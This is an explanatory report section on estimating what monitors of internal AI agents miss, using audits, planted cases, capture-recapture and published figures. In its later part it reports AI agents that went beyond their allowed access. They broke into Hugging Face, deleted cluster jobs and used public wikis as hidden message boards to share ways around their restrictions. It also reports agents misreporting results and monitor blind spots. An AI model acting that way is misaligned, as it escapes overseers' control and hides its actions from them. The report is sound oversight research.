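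The case for breaks and task rotation is indirect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter online and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If that is right, anything that keeps reviewers' attention on the task should help. But the study relied on self-reports and didn't test breaks or rotation. Both are cheap, so a company could try them and compare reviewers' accuracy on planted cases before and after.

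### Better context and stricter dismissals

Reviewers need context rather than more vigilance to handle benign triggers. An alarm about an agent that attacks a server should come with the user's request, the agent's permissions and a list of authorized security tests. Reviewers could then clear an authorized test in a minute or two instead of searching for the person who approved it. The evidence comes mainly from interviews in which analysts said they needed to know the network and the customer's business. But access to the information may not be enough, because analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study complained of missing information even though they had all the necessary tools.

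Ndichu and colleagues warn that suppressing every alarm of a usually harmless kind creates blind spots. One of the analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had a customer that sold a product called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm, because the same words form a command that deletes part of a database. The rule was poor, but the analysts couldn't turn it off. It is safer to exempt one known job for a limited time, and only for approved actions.

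Stricter rules for dismissing alarms address the error Anthropic found. The company says it is tightening its rules but has not published results. A rule might require the reviewer to name the evidence that makes a case harmless, such as the message in which the user requested a deletion. Because analysts often reach the right decision for the wrong reason, somebody should also check a sample of these explanations.

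If such a rule adds 5 minutes to a 15-minute review, the same staff can handle 375 alarms a day instead of 500, and the toy monitor's recall falls from 18.7% to 16.8%. Reviewers who now recognize 70% of bad cases would have to recognize about 78% to make up for the loss.

Strictness can also make reviewers escalate too many cases. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed some analysts who worked for outside customers and described pressure to report anything suspicious, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. If the company's reviewers escalated 10% of harmless cases instead of 1%, the investigators who receive those cases would get about 50 false reports a day instead of 5, and might start dismissing reports.

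## Estimating what the monitors miss

Suppose the company's reviewers confirm 39 bad trajectories in a month. The true number depends on the combined recall of the monitor and the reviewers. If combined recall is 80%, there were about 49. If it is 13%, as with the toy monitor and reviewers who recognize 70% of the bad cases they read, there were about 300. If it is 1%, there were about 3,900. The company can't estimate recall from the month's 15,000 flags, because nearly all of them are false, so it has to use information from outside its alarms.

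### Random audits

The simplest way to estimate what the monitors miss is to read a random sample of unflagged trajectories. Suppose staff read 50 a week for a year and find nothing wrong in all 2,600. By the rule of three, the share of bad trajectories could still be as high as 3/2,600, or 0.115%. That upper limit is 11,500 bad trajectories a day, while the company assumes there are 10. Reading 50 a day for a year and still finding nothing wrong would lower the limit to about 1,600 a day. Lowering it to 10 a day would take 3 million trajectories read with nothing wrong found, or 164 years at 50 a day.

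Anthropic's researchers also read about 50 trajectories a week, but the rule of three doesn't apply to this sample because the monitoring system picks trajectories that look suspicious.

The limits also assume that auditors recognize every bad trajectory they read. If they recognize only 70%, the limit of 11,500 a day becomes 16,500. The company also can't assume that unread trajectories are harmless. METR (2025) published a collection of agent runs for testing monitors, including 8,229 that it believed to be benign but had not checked thoroughly. It estimated that 6% of these, nearly 500 runs, were not benign. METR deliberately included misbehavior in the collection, so the 6% is not a base rate for ordinary work.

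Random audits work for common misbehavior that the monitor doesn't recognize. If agents misreport their test results in one trajectory in 500, a random sample of 2,600 trajectories has a more than 99% chance of containing an example.

### Weighting the sample

Auditors find more if they concentrate on trajectories with high scores. Weighting each bad trajectory they find by one divided by its chance of selection, as in the correction for selection bias, keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose agents misreport results in 10,000 unflagged trajectories a day, and 9,000 of these are among the 100,000 with the highest scores. The company splits its 2,600 audits as follows:

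| | Top 100,000 | Other 9.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bad trajectories a day | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Audits in the year | 600 | 2,000 |
| Bad trajectories found, on average | 54 | 0.2 |
| Number a day that each one represents | 167 | 4,950 |

The standard error of the estimate is about 2,500 a day, compared with 6,200 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need six times as many audits to reach the same standard error. Most of the error comes from the lower-scoring group. In four years out of five, the auditors would find nothing in that group and estimate a total of about 9,000, but a single find would add nearly 5,000. Dropping the group would make the estimate look steadier, but only by assuming that the monitor's low scores are correct.

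The gain from weighting an audit sample by a score depends on how well the score separates bad trajectories from harmless ones. A worsening mood, for example, only doubles the chance that a ChatGPT conversation violates OpenAI's rules. If a tenth of conversations showed a worsening mood, weighting the sample by it would save only about 1% of the audits.

When only one trajectory in a million is bad, even the best weighting leaves the estimate too imprecise to be useful. With 50 audits a day for a year, the best possible weights for the toy monitor would cut the standard error from 67 missed trajectories a day to 24, which is still about three times the true number of about 8.

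### Adding a model's verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small human audit with a model's verdicts on a much larger set of trajectories:

estimated rate = share the model judges bad + average of (reviewer's verdict − model's verdict)

Each verdict is 1 for bad and 0 for harmless. The first term comes from the large set, and the second uses the audited sample to correct the model's errors.

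Suppose 2% of trajectories contain exaggerated claims of success, and a model flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 2.29% of all trajectories, and the audits lower this estimate by 0.29 percentage points on average. With 2,600 audits, the standard error is 0.16 points, compared with 0.27 for the audits alone. Without the model, the company would need nearly three times as many audits to get the same precision.

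The method helps when the model's errors are rarer than the misbehavior. Here the model misclassifies 0.7% of trajectories, and 2% are bad. If only one trajectory in a million were bad, the same model would make 5,000 errors for every bad trajectory, and the correction would be far too noisy to use. A refined version of the method gives an unreliable model less weight, but the company would then have to rely on its audits again.

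### Planted cases

The company can also measure combined recall by creating bad trajectories. It has to insert them before the first monitor, without telling reviewers, and count how many the reviewers recognize at the end. In the previous section, it put such trajectories directly into the reviewers' queue to test their attention.

Suppose the company plants 100 cases a day. The toy monitor flags about 19 of them, so the test uses only about 19 reviews a day, and reviewers recognize 13. After 30 days, the company knows that the combined recall of the monitor and reviewers for such cases is about 13%, give or take roughly a percentage point. Dividing the 39 real catches by this recall gives 300 bad trajectories in the month, or 10 a day, with a 95% range of roughly 7 to 14 a day.

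This estimate is far more precise than any audit the company could afford, but it is accurate only if the monitor and the reviewers detect planted cases at the same rate as real ones.

Testing each stage separately can leave one poorly measured or untested. In the test described earlier, Anthropic's monitor flagged all five planted cases, but the second stage dropped one. With only five cases, the true share that the second stage keeps could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic ran no comparable test on the second stage behind its response-only monitor. If the company with the agents measured only its monitor, it would use a recall of 19% instead of 13% and so estimate 7 bad trajectories a day instead of 10.

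### GovAI's assessment of what companies publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, examines whether outsiders can judge this kind of monitoring. It covers the monitoring of agents that AI companies use for their own work, including safety research and model training. A misaligned model could abuse its access to this work, for example by sabotaging research into the risks of AI.

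As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about such monitoring. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every transcript employees had independently flagged.

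GovAI considers this insufficient for outsiders to assess how well the monitoring works overall. Anthropic's figures cover the monitors but not the whole chain, and a later filter can discard a transcript that a monitor has flagged. OpenAI's figure means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
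2. Publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer.
3. Publish the share of those attacks that the reviewer escalates.
4. Publish the delay between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks that might occur, because the recall figures are otherwise uninformative.

An outsider could use the first three figures to estimate recall for the whole system. If a company monitors 50% of its traffic, 80% of synthetic attacks in that traffic reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 70% of those, overall recall is 28%. From 20 confirmed cases, the outsider would estimate about 71 in total. The outsider would also need to know how many test cases each percentage is based on, since 80% could mean four out of five.

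Anthropic's published sampling rates already satisfy much of the first recommendation, and its test with five planted cases satisfies a small part of the second.

Even when a company publishes figures, outsiders still depend on its own tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside a company check whether flags reach the right reviewers soon enough to prevent harm. The evaluators could examine the queues, the filters and how the company handled past flags. Their findings can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitoring. The work is also expensive. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face by examining roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and the AI-assisted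 analysis cost about $400,000.

### Synthetic cases and real ones

GovAI's fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow, since nobody has many examples of the most serious misbehavior to copy. The choice of examples can also change the result a lot. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports miss rates from under 1% to 23% for one former OpenAI monitor, depending on how the synthetic cases were made. For every 100 cases the monitor catches, the lowest rate implies at most one miss and the highest about 30.

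Anthropic's April figures also vary between test sets. Its monitor of responses flagged 96% of one set of synthetic conversations but only 72% of a set of single synthetic responses. Its monitor of prompts and responses flagged 100% of synthetic transcripts that showed dangerous or scheming behavior, but only five of seven internal transcripts that staff chose because they showed reckless behavior or a security risk. An earlier version had flagged 92% of the synthetic transcripts and six of the seven internal ones. The new version would seem clearly better if judged only on the synthetic transcripts. Seven transcripts are too few to show that it was worse on real ones, since five out of seven is consistent with a true recall of 29% to 96%.

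Tests on real incidents avoid the question of whether synthetic cases resemble real misbehavior, but they include only misbehavior that somebody has already discovered. Anthropic's seven transcripts are more informative than seven that the monitor itself had flagged would be, because staff had often found them in other ways. A company can use both kinds of test. It should make its synthetic cases by several methods and report recall for each method separately, because an overall average could hide a kind of misbehavior that the monitor almost never flags.

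### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. A company can do the same with two independent ways of finding misbehavior. If the monitoring system finds n₁ bad trajectories, staff find n₂, and m appear on both lists, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

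Suppose monitoring finds 40 trajectories in a month, staff report 30, and 12 are on both lists. Monitoring found 12 of the 30 that staff reported, which suggests a recall of 40%. The estimated total is 40/0.4, or 100. The two lists together contain 58 different trajectories, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

This calculation fails if both detectors find the same obvious cases. Suppose there are 200 bad trajectories, 50 obvious and 150 subtle.

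| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad trajectories | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Found by monitoring | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Reported by staff | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| On both lists, on average | 24 | 0.3 | 24.3 |

The estimate is 55 × 33/24.3, or about 75, when the true total is 200, so monitoring appears to have 74% recall but actually has 28%. OpenAI's comparison with staff reports is an extreme case of this problem. If the monitor flags everything that staff flag, m equals n₂ and the estimated total is n₁, so the formula implies that the monitor misses nothing. GovAI objects that the same result would occur if staff noticed only obvious cases.

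If the detectors instead specialize in different kinds of misbehavior, few cases appear on both lists, so the estimate is too high. Estimating each kind separately can reduce both errors, but the estimates are unstable when the lists share few cases. The method also works if one detector is equally likely to find every bad trajectory. A random audit meets this condition, but at the company's base rate it would find almost no bad trajectories to compare with the other list.

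Anthropic could compare several detectors: automated monitoring, staff who review the model's work, security systems and, for outside use, complaints from users. Its monitoring found several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed, but did not report the two mass deletions of cluster jobs described earlier. To estimate how many cases all the detectors miss, Anthropic would have to count the cases found by each one and by more than one.

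### Late and outside discoveries

Incidents found late show that an earlier count was too low. The fourth break-in that Anthropic disclosed happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August, so the company's first search had found at most three quarters of the incidents.

A company with enough past incidents can correct for delays in discovery, as insurers do for accidents that customers haven't reported yet. If half of past incidents took more than six months to surface, and the company knows of three that happened six months ago, it should expect about three more from that time to surface. This correction leaves out incidents that never surface.

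Outsiders can find incidents too. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that researchers searching the internet in late August came across more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming. The researchers included Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. The agents had used the wiki as a message board to share answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), the agents were apparently allowed to read the internet but not to write to it. They first wrote to DseWiki on May 24, three months before the researchers found the edits.

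The researchers concluded from account names, internet addresses and other evidence that OpenAI had probably deployed the agents internally. They cautioned that they had only the public posts, not the agents' internal reasoning, and could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story but did not disclose what it had known or when it had learned of it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and took this as a sign that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. None of this establishes whether OpenAI's monitors flagged the activity, whether employees noticed it some other way, or how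 long either took. The incident shows that the public record was incomplete, but we can't use it to calculate the monitors' recall.

The first outside count was also too low. Within a week, Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reported more than 10 further websites, based on work by six sets of investigators and data Reuters had reviewed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a volunteer group that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these sites had only a few posts. Much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company.

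One of the searchers gave the original data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar names and phrases. This is efficient for finding more of the same activity, but it is likely to miss agents that wrote differently. Searchers who start from the same examples tend to find the same sites, so their lists could overlap heavily even if they had missed many others.

An investigation's scope also limits what it can find. Nolan reports that METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face break-in covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR examine transcripts from outside the period of its own four incidents.

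When someone outside the monitoring system discovers an incident, the company should trace what happened to the trajectory involved. The monitor may never have read it or may have given it a low score, a later filter may have dropped it, or a reviewer may have dismissed it. Each failure needs a different fix. For example, a stricter rule for reviewers won't help if the monitor never read the trajectory.

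### What silence proves

Suppose the company goes through a period in which reviewers find no bad trajectories among the flags. If the monitor has 19% recall, reviewers recognize every bad case, and an average of μ bad trajectories occur in such a period, the chance of no true alarm is

e^(−0.19μ)

The probability of seeing no true alarms falls to 5% when μ is 3/0.19, so at 95% confidence, a period without any is compatible with an average of up to about 16 bad trajectories per period. With perfect recall the limit would be 3, and with reviewers who recognize only 70% of bad cases it would be about 23. At an average of 10 bad trajectories a day, about one day in seven would pass without a true alarm even if reviewers made no mistakes.

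A longer period without alarms is stronger evidence that bad trajectories are rare. A year without alarms is also compatible with about 16 bad trajectories, but spread over the whole year. This estimate assumes that recall is similar for every kind of misbehavior. If the monitor catches 38% of data thefts and no unwanted deletions, and the two are equally common in the tests, its average recall is 19%. The absence of alarms then limits the number of thefts to about 8 but does not limit the number of deletions.

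IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in five months, OpenAI's system read tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity but none of the highest. If its recall for the most severe cases was 90%, there were probably no more than about three such cases, but there could have been 150 if recall was 2%. Even 150 cases in 30 million trajectories would be one in 200,000, so the absence of alerts shows that such cases were rare, unless recall was close to zero.

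Anthropic unknowingly switched off its biology classifiers for outside workers, and the same setting stopped the system from recording flags, so recall was zero. Nearly a year without a flag was therefore compatible with any amount of misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 later checked every message people had sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To turn the absence of confirmed misuse into an upper limit on misuse, Anthropic would need to know what share of dangerous requests Sonnet 5 recognizes in such a search.
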